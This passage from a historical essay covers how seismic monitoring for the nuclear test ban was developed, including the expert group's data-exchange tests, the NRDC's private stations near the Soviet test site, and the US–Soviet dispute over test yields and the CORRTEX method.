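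After the test, the group dropped the plan for several data centres and chose a single one. It also divided the stations into about 50 primary stations, which would send waveforms continuously, and 100 or more auxiliary stations, which would send them on request to help locate events the primary network had already detected.

The change removed the need to reconcile four lists, but it also meant Moscow and Washington would no longer run parallel centres whose results anyone could compare. Under the treaty, member states receive the raw data as well as the centre's results, so a government that distrusts the centre can repeat the analysis if it has the experts.

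### The third test

The single centre needed better software to decide which signals belonged to the same event. The usual programs started from a trial location and searched for combinations of signals that might fit it. NORSAR had developed a different method in 1989, and the new centre adapted it for worldwide use. The computer covers the globe with a grid of 2,562 points. For each point, it checks for signals that match the times waves would take to travel from there to the stations. When enough stations have matching signals, it records an event.

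NORSAR also contributed threshold monitoring, which uses the signals and noise actually recorded at each moment to calculate the largest event that the network could have missed at a given place. Seismologists usually calculate the smallest event that a network would detect there. If a large earthquake elsewhere drowns out weak signals for a few minutes, the calculated maximum rises, and analysts know which minutes to examine more closely.

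The third test began full operation on 1 January 1995, while diplomats were negotiating the Comprehensive Test Ban. The United States hosted the centre in Arlington, Virginia. It had about 50 full-time staff and cost an estimated $30 million a year.

After the first year, *Monitoring a CTBT* (Ringdal, 1996) reported that one centre could handle all the seismic data the treaty would require. In regions with enough stations, the network detected and located events about as well as theory predicted. But recruiting countries had been harder and slower than planned, and many could take part only with money or technical help from others. Some communication links were inadequate, and the methods for proving that data were genuine still needed work.

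The network also needed calibration before it could meet its goal of locating each event on land to within 1,000 square kilometres, the area of a circle about 36 kilometres across. The treaty later limited inspectors to searching an area of the same size, so a less accurate location could send them to the wrong place.

### What went into the treaty

The treaty's International Monitoring System includes 50 primary seismic stations. The negotiators took many of them from the third test, whose stations were often well equipped and in quiet places. The group proposed the network of auxiliary stations, and the negotiators settled on 120 after small changes. They also adopted the single data centre, now in Vienna, and the national centres that exchange data with it.

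The United States kept the Arlington centre open until March 2000, while the Vienna centre was being built up, and then donated its software. Many of the group's experts later worked for the treaty's preparatory organisation or represented their countries there.

### Why the group succeeded

Dahlman, who chaired the group for thirteen years, gives several reasons for its success. It had a long mandate and chose its own leaders, so it had only two chairmen in twenty years, whereas most international bodies rotate the post. Being part of the disarmament conference linked it to diplomats and made it easier for governments to pay for stations and tests. VERTIC reached similar conclusions, but it drew on Dahlman's account, had funding from the Norwegian foreign ministry and was exploring a similar group for nuclear disarmament. In 2025, according to a United Nations transcript, Brazil and Norway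 presented a resolution to create such a group.

The evidence is stronger for some of these reasons than for others. The group's formal link to the negotiations clearly mattered. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation, quotes the negotiators' mandate as directing them to take the group's work into account. The group received its long mandate only after a trial period under two shorter ones, which ended in March 1978 and July 1979. The third mandate began in August 1979 and was still in force in 1991.

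Participation was voluntary and each country was supposed to cover its own costs, but the United States paid far more than anyone else. Besides the Arlington centre, it paid for many of the communication links and much of the Norwegian work. From 1984 to 1987, the US Defense Department's research agency gave NORSAR about six million kroner a year for NORESS. The group therefore relied heavily on the defence budget of one of the two rivals.

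The end of the Cold War explains much of the timing. For its first ten years the group worked mainly with parameters, and it could move beyond them only after the Soviet position changed. Negotiations on the treaty began in 1994, after the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain had stopped testing. There is no evidence in the record that the group brought about those decisions. Ringdal and colleagues attribute the third test's success partly to the political climate and the trust that members had built over the years.

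The other monitoring methods in the treaty give some idea of what would have happened without the group. Negotiators also wanted to detect radioactive particles and gases, sound in the ocean, and very low-frequency sound in the air. Few countries had shared their knowledge of these methods, and no standing group had tested them, but experts still agreed on 80 radionuclide, 11 underwater-sound and 60 infrasound stations before the talks ended in 1996. So twenty years of joint research were not essential to agreeing on a network.

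The comparison is imperfect because many members of the group also helped design these networks, and Dahlman says the seismic system served as their template. The preparation had a clearer effect on how ready the methods were. The seismic network and its data centre were already operating when the treaty opened for signature, whereas Dahlman describes infrasound and the detection of radioactive noble gases as in their infancy. The negotiators left out optical sensors and electromagnetic pulse detectors, partly because too few countries had experience with them.

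### Twenty years of work

The group held its last session in August 1996, twenty years after its first. Politics caused only part of the delay. The Soviet Union accepted wider use of waveforms in July 1986, but the third test did not begin until January 1995. Even with both rivals cooperating, the group took eight and a half years to get from that decision to a working prototype. An AI agreement would need to move much faster.

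The group's original mandate had included identifying seismic events as well as detecting and locating them. But in 1991 the group reported that it had "not yet" addressed identification, although it called the subject crucial for governments that wanted to check compliance. The second test had given the group its first common set of data.

The treaty negotiators left the final judgement on each event to the member states. The Vienna centre locates events and can produce lists without those that look natural, but the treaty is vague about how it should filter them out. A government that suspects a test has to make its own case, and at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council must vote for an inspection. Ringdal and colleagues expect making that case to be hardest for developing countries, which may lack the experts to assess a suspicious event themselves.

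## American seismologists at the Soviet test site, 1986 to 1988

While the Group of Scientific Experts was still planning its exchange of waveforms, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) was placing seismometers near the main Soviet test site. It signed its agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences on 28 May 1986, and its team set up the first station at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan on 9 July. The NRDC, an environmental group founded by lawyers in 1970, had no seismologists of its own. It acted without a mandate from the US government, which opposed a complete test ban.

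### How the project began

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear testing on 6 August 1985 and asked the United States to do the same, but the Reagan administration refused. Its officials suggested that the Soviets might be cheating with small tests in Kazakhstan, since stations in Norway already closely monitored the other Soviet site, in the Arctic.

Two months later the physicist Evgeny Velikhov met Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who chaired the Federation of American Scientists, at a conference in Copenhagen. Velikhov was a vice president of the Soviet Academy and a close adviser to Gorbachev. He suggested inviting a credible third party to check that the Soviet Union was not testing. Von Hippel found three candidates: Parliamentarians for Global Action, an international association of legislators; Jack Evernden, a seismologist at the US Geological Survey; and Thomas Cochran,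 a physicist at the NRDC (Von Hippel and Kurokawa, *Citizen Scientist*, 2019).

The NRDC, the Parliamentarians and the Geological Survey all sent people to a meeting in Moscow in May 1986, but only the NRDC was free to go ahead. The Parliamentarians could not monitor a pause in testing that the United States had not joined. The Reagan administration would not let the Geological Survey take part, which ruled out an official American network at the Soviet site.

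Cochran had arrived at a similar plan independently. In the CNDSI Oral History Project's *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran* (2026), he explains that he had been trying to work out how many tests the United States had kept secret, and realised that seismometers just outside the Nevada Test Site could detect them. Nobody would have funded monitoring only the American side, so a colleague suggested monitoring both countries. Cochran drafted identical letters to Reagan and Gorbachev, but dropped the idea after a Soviet diplomat insisted that the letters also call on the United States to stop testing.

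Charles Archambeau, a seismologist at the University of Colorado, provided the scientific expertise. The Parliamentarians had already commissioned him to design a monitoring system, and he had proposed clusters of stations around the test sites. At the NRDC's request he recruited Jonathan Berger and James Brune of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in San Diego, whose team ran the stations. The NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks and got an export licence for the equipment in little more than a week, according to Cochran's *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (1987).

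### Permission from Moscow and Washington

Cochran has given two accounts of how much permission Velikhov had when he signed. In his 1987 talk he said that Velikhov had obtained government approval for "the basic idea" by 28 May. In 2026 he said that Velikhov had invited the Americans without all the permissions he needed, and never got them. Both accounts can be true if the government had approved the project in principle but had not decided where foreigners could go and what they could record.

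When the team reached Moscow in early July with 20 tons of equipment, Velikhov was in hospital and officials said the team could not go to the test site. Cochran then negotiated a memorandum stating that recording nuclear tests was "not necessary to the success of the joint research". This removed the main Soviet objection and the team left for Karkaralinsk, but the concession meant it would miss data once Soviet testing resumed.

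The Politburo discussed the project only after the Americans had arrived. Velikhov told von Hippel that hardliners objected to letting foreigners in while the United States gave nothing in return, and that Gorbachev afterwards privately suggested not proceeding. Velikhov said he answered, "Sorry, boss, they're already there." The exchange rests on Velikhov's word, but there is other evidence of resistance. *Советско-американский проект по мониторингу подземных ядерных испытаний* (Amramina and Pilipenko, 2018), a Russian history of the project, reports that the Soviet defence ministry and the ministry responsible for nuclear weapons both opposed monitoring agreements with the United States at the time.

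American officials were also divided. Before the May trip, the NRDC's chairman, Adrian DeWind, briefed Deputy Secretary of State John Whitehead, who replied with a short letter asking him to keep American policy in mind. DeWind and Cochran took this as permission. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, criticised the project in public. The NRDC wrote in its *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) that it had received "quiet encouragement" from others in the government and was interested in handing the project over to the government.

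### Why high frequencies mattered

Most earthquake studies use slow vibrations of a few cycles a second (hertz). Berger's team chose instruments that could record up to 100 hertz, because fast vibrations help counter two ways of hiding a test.

One way to hide a nuclear test is to set off the device just after a large earthquake. The waves from a distant earthquake are mostly low-frequency, so an analyst can filter them out. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) reproduces two filtered versions of a Norwegian recording from 14 September 1979. The version covering 1.2 to 3.2 hertz shows only a distant earthquake. The version covering 3.2 to 5.2 hertz also shows a sharp spike from a Soviet test of about 0.5 kilotons. Von Hippel showed Gorbachev a recording of this kind in July 1986.

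The other is decoupling, which weakens slow vibrations more than fast ones. In 1966 the United States set off a small nuclear device in a salt cavity in Mississippi. Amramina and Pilipenko report that the cavity reduced the signal about 60-fold at 1 to 2 hertz, where theory had predicted about 200-fold, and less than 60-fold at 10 to 30 hertz.

In a 1986 study, Evernden, Archambeau and a colleague used this effect to calculate that 25 high-frequency stations inside the Soviet Union and 15 outside could verify a ban on tests above 1 kiloton, even if the Soviets tested in cavities. Their result depended on finding quiet enough places for the stations and on the rock carrying vibrations of 30 to 40 hertz over long distances. The stations in Kazakhstan could test both assumptions.

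### Three stations on granite

The stations at Karkaralinsk, Bayanaul and Karasu formed a triangle around the test site. Cochran gave their distance from the site as about 200 kilometres. Other accounts range from 100 to 300 kilometres, perhaps because the site is large. All three stations stood on granite hills that rise several hundred metres above the steppe.

The team began with portable instruments on the surface, mostly on loan from Scripps. Soviet crews then drilled holes 70 to 100 metres deep to get the permanent seismometers away from wind and other surface noise, built vaults, brought in power lines and set up trailers for the staff. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) describes a recording system that took 250 readings a second. Capturing a 100-hertz vibration takes at least two readings per cycle, or 200 a second, so this left a small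 margin. The permanent instruments were running by the spring of 1987.

The background noise was moderate. *Studies of High-Frequency Seismic Noise in Eastern Kazakhstan* found it roughly equal to that of an existing American test network and 10 to 20 decibels above that of a very quiet site in Texas. At two stations, the boreholes cut the noise above 20 hertz by about 10 decibels in light wind, to roughly a third of its amplitude at the surface, and by more in strong wind. The surface at Karasu was much noisier.

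The first evidence on how far fast vibrations travel came within two weeks, when the Karkaralinsk station recorded a magnitude 4.6 earthquake 626 kilometres away on 21 July 1986. The signal was clearly above the noise up to at least 30 hertz, where the recorder's filter cut it off. But an earthquake of that size produces a much stronger signal than a small hidden test, so the team needed small explosions whose size, place and time it knew in advance.

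### The explosions of September 1987

In early September 1987, American and Soviet scientists set off three buried charges of chemical explosive, two of 10 tons and one of 20. One was on the test site itself, according to Amramina and Pilipenko. The charges were supposed to produce about the same signal as a 1-kiloton nuclear explosion in a cavity. The Mississippi result suggests this was reasonable, since a 1-kiloton explosion with its signal weakened 60-fold would look roughly like an ordinary 17-ton explosion.

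*High-frequency seismic observation in Eastern Kazakhstan, USSR* gives the measurements, which the scientists made 156 to 637 kilometres from the explosions.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Strongest signal, fast crustal wave (Pg) | 400 times the noise |
| Strongest signal, slower wave trapped in the crust (Lg) | 200 times the noise |
| Highest frequency at which Lg was twice the noise, about 250 km away | About 50 hertz |
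| The same, more than 600 km away | About 14 hertz |
| Magnitude of a 10-ton charge | 2.8 to 3.3, depending on the formula |

On 3 September, waves from an earthquake south of New Zealand happened to reach the instruments about a minute before those from one of the 10-ton charges. The explosion still stood out because of its higher frequencies. Amramina and Pilipenko recount that many of the people present thought the charge had gone off early. Holly Eissler, a Scripps seismologist, recognised a distant earthquake from the trace alone.

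Archambeau, quoted by Physics Today in *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Agreements Yield New Seismic Data* (1987), concluded that stations could detect high-frequency signals from such explosions "well beyond 1000 km". He inferred that they could therefore detect a decoupled 1-kiloton test over more than 3 million square kilometres, the area of a circle with a radius of 1,000 kilometres. These distances were well beyond the greatest at which the team had measured. The 1986 study relied on frequencies of 30 to 40 hertz, and the Lg wave was lost in the noise at those frequencies by about 600 kilometres.

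The results were also limited to Kazakhstan. When the team repeated the experiment in southern Nevada, the noise was about the same but the signals above 1 hertz were much weaker, so the difference came from the rock. Berger told the Los Angeles Times (*Gear Put in Desert to Supply Data to Soviets*) that the rock in Kazakhstan was old, hard and little disturbed by faults. He estimated that about 90 per cent of Soviet underground weapons tests had taken place there. But a government that wanted to hide a test could choose a region where waves fade faster.

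The findings for the test site were firmer. Amramina and Pilipenko conclude that three stations 200 to 300 kilometres away could detect explosions of about 10 tons and locate them to within 3 to 5 kilometres. They interviewed seismologists who had taken part and found that most of the results had not surprised specialists. But the data were new to scientists outside the Soviet Union. Physics Today described them as the first publicly available local measurements of how waves spread from explosions of known size near the Soviet site.

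### What each government refused

The Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987 and made the team switch off its stations for every test. Two months later, Cochran said that a military officer flew to each station a few days before a test to seal the instruments, and an official came back the day after the test to let the team restart them. The team needed time to get back to all three stations, so the stations were off for about half of those two months.

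The order did not surprise the Americans. The Associated Press, in *Soviets Apparently Ready to Resume Nuclear Tests*, quoted Jacob Scherr, an NRDC lawyer who was at Karkaralinsk, saying the Soviets had told them earlier what would happen if there was a test. Cochran had raised the matter with Gorbachev the week before, without success. According to the Los Angeles Times, the opposition came from the Soviet military.

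Cochran argued that the shutdowns did little harm, because the project was meant to show that stations could detect secret tests, and these tests were not secret. Each order to switch off gave the Americans official advance notice of a Soviet test, which no outsider had received before. This is a fair defence of the project as an experiment, but the arrangement would have been useless in a treaty, because a state that can switch off the stations for days at a time can carry out other tests while they are off. The shutdowns also kept the team from recording large Soviet tests at close range, which would have helped with the dispute over their yields.

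In September 1986 the NRDC invited five Soviet seismologists to the United States to help choose sites around the Nevada Test Site. The US administration delayed their visas, then said they could see the proposed sites only if they first watched a nuclear explosion in Nevada and a demonstration of CORRTEX. This American method estimates yield from how fast the shock wave crushes a cable buried near the explosion. The administration wanted the Soviet government to accept CORRTEX for checking the Threshold Test Ban, but Moscow considered it irrelevant to a complete ban and refused to let the seismologists attend.

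The visitors therefore got only seven days in the country, which they spent in California in November 1986, choosing the sites from slides, rock samples and geological maps. In February 1987 the NRDC invited three Soviet seismologists to work in the United States for two months, and the administration set the same condition. Cochran accused the administration of being "afraid of scientific truth". He was not a neutral source, but Physics Today reported the same visa terms.

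In October 1987 American scientists, working by themselves, lowered a seismometer into a borehole at Deep Springs, California, about 80 kilometres from the Nevada site, and prepared to do the same at two places in Nevada. The stations sent their data by satellite to Scripps, which was to forward them to the Soviet Union by courier. Soviet scientists began fieldwork in April 1988, for the explosions in Nevada, and installed a Soviet digital recording system next to the American one at Deep Springs. Scherr said then that the Soviets finally had the same freedom to do research that the Americans had had for almost two years, according to the Los Angeles Times report *U.S., Soviet Scientists to Work Jointly at A-Test Site in Nevada*.

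| | Around the Soviet site | Around the Nevada site |
|---|---|---|
| First instruments | July 1986 | February 1987 |
| Permanent instruments | Spring 1987 | October 1987 |
| Visiting scientists in the field | From July 1986 | From April 1988 |
| Recording of the host's nuclear tests | Forbidden | Allowed |

American scientists could work in Kazakhstan but could not record Soviet tests there. The American stations did record American tests for Soviet scientists, who could not visit those stations until 1988.

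### From private to public money

The NRDC and the Academy had already found a way around the ban on recording. On 25 June 1987 they signed a second agreement, for five stations that would be free to record Soviet tests because they were more than 1,000 kilometres from the test site. Both sides would receive all the data. In return, the Americans accepted a smaller role, with the Academy staffing the stations and asking for help when needed. One purpose of the new network was to support the waveform exchange that the Group of Scientific Experts was planning.

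The NRDC soon stopped paying for the work. In April 1988 the Geological Survey and IRIS, a consortium of American universities doing seismological research, set up a joint seismic programme with the Soviet Academy's Institute of Physics of the Earth. The administration had excluded the Geological Survey from the work two years earlier. Cochran (1990) told the Senate in *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols* that Congress paid the American share through the nuclear monitoring budget of the Defense Department's research agency. Scripps stayed on as the main contractor. The programme operated under an existing environmental protection agreement between the two governments, so they did not have to negotiate a new one.

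By September 1988, four of the five stations were working, at Obninsk, Arti, Kislovodsk and Garm. By mid-1990 the scientists expected the network to grow to 19 stations. Arti and Obninsk were by then among the three stations that the United States could use to measure Soviet tests under the new protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty.

### What a private group could do

The NRDC's main advantage was that it could start without settling the political question. A government that put stations in another country would have had to say how it planned to use the results, and the Reagan administration did not want a test ban. The NRDC could also accept terms that a government would probably have rejected as one-sided, such as a promise not to insist on recording tests. An article in Physics Today in November 1989 compared independent scientists to scouts, who map technical territory that government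 experts can occupy later. According to the article, officials were reluctant to explore new ideas because doing so could limit their options.

The arrangement suited Velikhov too. Working with a private partner let him show Soviet openness to the American public and Congress while the administration held back, and the project soon influenced congressional votes on testing. In September 1987 he and the NRDC took three members of Congress to see the stations and then a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which the US government considered a violation of the 1972 treaty on missile defence. Some of the visitors annoyed their hosts by calling the building shoddy. They agreed that the radar would break the treaty if it ever operated, but thought it poorly suited to directing a missile defence.

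The NRDC could not issue visas, keep the stations running during Soviet tests or obtain the secret yields of past tests. It also could not make the US government use its data or change its view of Soviet compliance. The project also had a political aim. Its first stated objective was to demonstrate that verification "is not an obstacle" to a test ban, so it had announced its conclusion before it collected any data. Opponents of a ban had reason to be wary of that conclusion, but the scientists published their measurements, so opponents could check them.

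In July 1989 Velikhov and Cochran organised a follow-up on the Black Sea, where American and Soviet scientists measured the radiation from a nuclear warhead on a cruise missile aboard the Soviet cruiser Slava. A Soviet detector on a helicopter picked up neutrons up to 70 metres away, though a Soviet scientist had told Velikhov that his instrument could detect warheads from a mile away.

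## The dispute over Soviet yields and the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988

The American team in Kazakhstan had to switch off its instruments whenever the Soviet Union tested a weapon, so it could not measure the size of those tests. The US and Soviet governments had been arguing about their size since the 1970s. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited tests to 150 kilotons. Seismic records were the main evidence, and the dispute was mainly about how to convert them into yields.

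### A limit and a missing calibration

The 150-kiloton limit came from politics rather than seismology. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the director of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and President Nixon proposed 100 when he arrived in Moscow in 1974. Overnight, Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger insisted on at least 150, and Henry Kissinger raised the American offer before the Soviets had replied. Seismologists could easily detect explosions of any of these sizes but had difficulty telling 140 kilotons from 160.

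As a remedy, the treaty's original protocol required each side to give the other the yields of two past tests from each geologically distinct testing area once the treaty was ratified. But the US Senate did not consent to ratification, partly because some senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately enough. The United States therefore did not get the data that would have made its measurements more accurate. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, adds that the treaty gave neither side a way to check the other's figures, so many experts doubted their value.

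The two governments began observing the 150-kiloton limit in April 1976. The US Air Force centre that monitors foreign tests soon reported Soviet explosions well above it. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government strongly rejected the charge.

### Hot rock under Nevada

American analysts had derived their formula from tests in Nevada and French tests in the Algerian Sahara. Under Nevada, the movement of tectonic plates has left the upper mantle, the layer below the Earth's crust, unusually hot and perhaps partly molten. Hot rock absorbs much of the energy of P waves. The rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan is old, cold and solid, so P waves lose much less energy there, and the Nevada formula overestimates the yield of explosions.

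The Americans had seen this error in one of their own tests. In 1965 they set off Longshot, an 80-kiloton explosion, on an Alaskan island where the mantle is cooler than under Nevada. The Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons, 3.75 times the actual yield. Seismologists had found that magnitude in Nevada rises by 0.81 for each tenfold increase in yield, so this corresponds to an error of about 0.46 in magnitude (0.81 × log 3.75).

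To deal with the problem, seismologists add a bias correction to the formula:

M = A + B log Y + bias correction

An analyst subtracts the correction from the measured magnitude and works out the yield. Without Soviet explosions of known yield, seismologists had to estimate the correction indirectly. One way was to compare P waves with Rayleigh waves, which travel along the Earth's surface and largely bypass the hot mantle. When explosions in the two countries produced equally strong Rayleigh waves, the P waves from Nevada were 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units weaker. Measurements of heat flow, electrical conductivity and the loss of high frequencies also pointed to hot rock under Nevada.

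### Half the correction

In 1977 the Air Force centre's scientific panel unanimously accepted that Soviet magnitudes needed a correction, but it recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested. The panel wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating the yield of a Soviet test. As a result, legal tests close to the limit could look like violations.

The government kept its constants secret, but published figures give an idea of the effect. With a slope of 0.81, a correction of 0.35 reduces the estimated yield by a factor of 2.7, and half that correction reduces it by a factor of 1.6. If 0.35 was right, a Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons would still have appeared to be about 247 kilotons with half the correction applied.

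The government raised the correction several times over the next decade, as further panels recommended, but it kept making the charge. By 1988 the case for it was weak. The Office of Technology Assessment found that, with a correction below 0.35, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had best estimates above 150 kilotons. The same method put about as many American tests over the limit. Such results are expected if both countries were testing up to 150 kilotons, since about half of the estimates for tests at the limit will be above it.

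The seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues had calculated yields for the six largest Kazakh tests of 1976 to 1986 using a correction of 0.35. P waves alone gave yields of 140 to 176 kilotons, averaging 153. Including surface waves where they had the data lowered the highest yield to 161 and the average to 150. These figures are not an independent check, because Sykes was on the study's advisory panel and he and his colleagues had chosen 0.35 to make the P-wave yields agree with the surface-wave yields. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designed nuclear weapons and had little reason to help the case for a test ban, provided a better check. It concluded from statistical studies that the Soviets were observing a limit consistent with 150 kilotons.

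Those who suspected cheating also pointed out that the largest explosions at the Kazakh site had become markedly bigger about two years into the treaty. If the Soviets had been testing up to the limit before then, they must have been exceeding it afterwards. But they might have started below the limit, or moved their larger tests to Kazakhstan from their Arctic site. A similar rise had also occurred in the two years before the treaty.

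American seismologists argued about this in public. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) attributes the charges to a failure to allow for the differences between the two sites. Amramina and Pilipenko report that the experts who believed the Soviets had exceeded the limit were mostly connected to government institutions, and that the range of opinion let the Reagan administration pick whichever view suited it. Soviet censors cut articles on the question out of the Western journals that reached Soviet libraries, even those arguing that the Soviet Union had kept to the treaty.

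### What a factor of two means

Even with the right bias correction, yield estimates vary. The rock under a station may strengthen or weaken the waves, and some explosions pass more of their energy into the ground than others. American officials put the overall uncertainty at a factor of two, which means that 95 per cent of estimates for a 150-kiloton test will fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. About half will fall between 118 and 190, and only about 1 in 40 will be 300 or more.

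The Nixon and Ford administrations thought this accurate enough. They reasoned that they would notice a series of tests above the limit, and that a single test they missed would give the Soviets little military advantage.

The Reagan administration presented the same uncertainty to Congress as a loophole. In early 1987 Robert Barker, a Defense Department official who led the American side in the testing negotiations, told Senate committees that a Soviet test with an estimated yield of 150 kilotons might, "with 95 percent probability", have been as large as 300 or as small as 75. He warned that violations of 300 to 450 kilotons could matter militarily. A 300-kiloton test has only about 1 chance in 40 of producing an estimate of 150 or less, and the same chance of producing one of 600 or more. Barker's wording is close to the standard definition of the range, but it sounds as if such a test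 would usually pass for a legal one.

A smaller violation would be easier to hide. With a factor-of-two uncertainty, a 200-kiloton test has about a 1 in 5 chance of appearing to be within the limit. The chance that five such tests would all appear legal is about 1 in 2,500 if the errors are independent. A government cannot choose the direction of a random error. But a systematic error, such as a wrong bias correction, shifts every estimate in the same direction, and a government that knew about one could exploit it. The correction adopted in 1977 made Soviet tests look too large, so it would not have helped the Soviets hide a violation.

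In June 1988 William Burns, the director of the arms control agency, explained to a House committee why the United States called Soviet violations likely. The aim, he said, was to verify beyond reasonable doubt that the Soviets were complying, and the United States could not yet do so. Burns was treating a lack of proof of compliance as evidence of violations.

### Combining independent methods

Seismologists can reduce random error by measuring the same explosion in several ways. If each method has an uncertainty factor of K, and the errors of the Z methods are independent, the combined factor F is

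F = K^(1/√Z)

The square root appears because averaging Z independent measurements of magnitude divides the random error by √Z. Magnitude depends on the logarithm of yield, so dividing the error in magnitude by √Z means taking the √Z-th root of the uncertainty factor in yield.

| Number of methods, each with a factor of 2 | Combined factor | 95% range for a 150-kiloton test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 75–300 |
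| 2 | 1.6 | 94–240 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 100–225 |

The US Defense Department's research agency tried combining several methods of estimating yield on Nevada tests with known yields. The estimates had an uncertainty factor of 1.45 using P waves alone, 1.74 using Lg waves, which travel through the crust, and 2.13 using a measure of the total force of the source. An average that gave more weight to the better methods reduced the factor to 1.33.

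Averaging cannot remove a systematic error that affects all the estimates, so most seismologists expected yield estimates for large explosions at the Soviet site to be accurate only to within a factor of 1.5 to 1.6 until someone calibrated the site. This was still better than the factor of two that officials continued to quote, which came from using P waves alone.

### How CORRTEX works

The Reagan administration wanted to use CORRTEX, which American scientists had developed in the mid-1970s. It is a hydrodynamic method, meaning it measures the shock wave while the pressure is still so high that rock behaves like a fluid.

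1. A crew drills a second hole parallel to the one that will hold the bomb, about ten metres away for a yield near 150 kilotons. Surveyors measure the distance between the holes with laser or gyroscopic instruments.
2. The crew lowers an electrical cable to below the depth of the bomb.
3. A recorder on the surface sends electrical pulses down the cable and times their return, which shows how long the cable is.
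4. When the bomb explodes, a burst of electromagnetic radiation reaches the recorder and marks the starting time.
5. The shock wave spreads outwards, crushing and short-circuiting the cable from near the bomb upwards. The recorder measures how quickly the cable shortens, and analysts use the geometry of the holes to calculate how far the shock wave has travelled.
6. The analysts find the yield that best fits these distances.

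The simplest formula for the last step comes from tests in several kinds of rock:

R = 6.29 Y^(1/3) (t / Y^(1/3))^0.475

R is the distance of the shock wave from the bomb in metres, t is the time since the explosion in milliseconds and Y is the yield in kilotons. After one millisecond, the shock wave has travelled 15.1 metres from a 150-kiloton explosion and 17.1 metres from a 300-kiloton explosion. Since doubling the yield adds only two metres, a small error in distance causes a large error in the estimated yield. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that an error of one metre changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons for yields near 150 kilotons.

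The formula works for only a short time. For a 150-kiloton explosion, analysts use measurements from about 0.5 to 2.6 milliseconds after detonation, when the shock wave is 11 to 24 metres away. During that time the shock wave moves at nearly the same speed in most of the rocks the Americans had tested. The formula may fail in untested rocks, and there were exceptions even among the tested ones. For one small explosion in alluvium, loose sediment deposited by water, the formula gave only about 60 per cent of the true yield.

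The design of the test can also distort the yield estimate. Engineers place the bomb in a long canister with measuring equipment. Van der Vink and Paine report that if the bomb is at one end, energy flowing to the other end can change the apparent yield by a factor of three or four. A country using CORRTEX on a rival's test would therefore need rules on the canister's size and how the hole is filled, as well as samples of the surrounding rock.

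In 1986 the administration predicted that CORRTEX would be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 at Soviet sites. The prediction was based on four trials in Nevada that used a second hole, and it applied only to explosions above 50 kilotons in familiar kinds of rock. According to van der Vink and Paine, officials often left out the condition about rock when they compared CORRTEX with seismology in public.

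CORRTEX cannot find secret tests, because inspectors have to know where and when the explosion will happen and need the host's permission to drill beside the bomb. It could therefore help enforce a limit on the size of declared tests but not a complete ban.

### The argument over CORRTEX

In a statement of 17 August 1988, the White House called CORRTEX a direct measurement and "the most accurate technique available" for verifying the treaty (Reagan Library, 1988). C. Paul Robinson, by then the chief American negotiator, said it left little or no opportunity to conceal a test's real yield. The Soviets preferred seismology, which did not require foreigners to work a few metres from a nuclear bomb.

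The Office of Technology Assessment's study, published that May, had concluded that CORRTEX would not be significantly more accurate than "well-calibrated seismic means". If the test site was calibrated and they used several kinds of waves, seismologists could expect the same factor of 1.3 for large explosions. For explosions below about 50 kilotons, they would also need stations inside the Soviet Union. Soviet seismologists had told their American colleagues that they achieved a factor of 1.2 at their own site. According to the study, CORRTEX would be useful for independently measuring a few explosions to calibrate the site, but would not be needed after that.

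Both factors of 1.3 were predictions based on experience in Nevada. In May 1988 nobody had used CORRTEX at a Soviet site, and American seismologists had no Soviet explosion of confirmed yield to calibrate such a site. The two sides in Washington disagreed mainly about whether to use CORRTEX a few times or on every large test.

At a House hearing in June, administration witnesses called the study flawed. The committee asked them for technical evidence and got none. Its chairman then called their charges "unsupportable and unsubstantiated" in a foreword to the printed record.

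The administration also complained that seismologists had no hard data from the Soviet Union, but it turned down chances to collect some. In 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 seismic stations there. The Soviets seemed willing, but the White House rejected the plan. In June 1988 the administration told the House committee that comparing data from such stations with CORRTEX measurements would serve "no practical purpose".

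Van der Vink and Paine believe that the administration promoted CORRTEX partly to delay a complete test ban. Neither was neutral, since van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study and Paine worked for the NRDC, which had set up the unofficial stations in Kazakhstan. But they could also cite Frank Gaffney, an opponent of a ban who had recently left a senior post in the Defense Department. He wrote in September 1988 that some officials regarded the limitations of CORRTEX "as virtues". CORRTEX could not verify a complete ban, so the more time negotiators spent on it, the easier it would be to put off a ban.

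### Preparing two explosions

In December 1987 the two governments agreed to try both methods on real nuclear tests. Each side could measure one or two explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons at the other's site, according to the Los Angeles Times report *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*. Delegations visited both sites in January 1988, and the foreign ministers signed the detailed agreement in Moscow at the end of May.

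The procedures had to let each side measure a bomb without learning how it worked. *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*, in the Los Angeles Times, describes the arrangements at the Nevada Test Site. The rules filled 105 pages. Soviet specialists had worked there since April, and 45 were present in August. An orange plastic fence surrounded their trailers, and Americans could enter only by invitation. Another fence protected the cables running from the Soviet instruments down to the bomb, with signs warning that guards might use deadly force. The United States carried out six other nuclear tests during the visit, but kept the Soviet specialists in the base town of Mercury each time.

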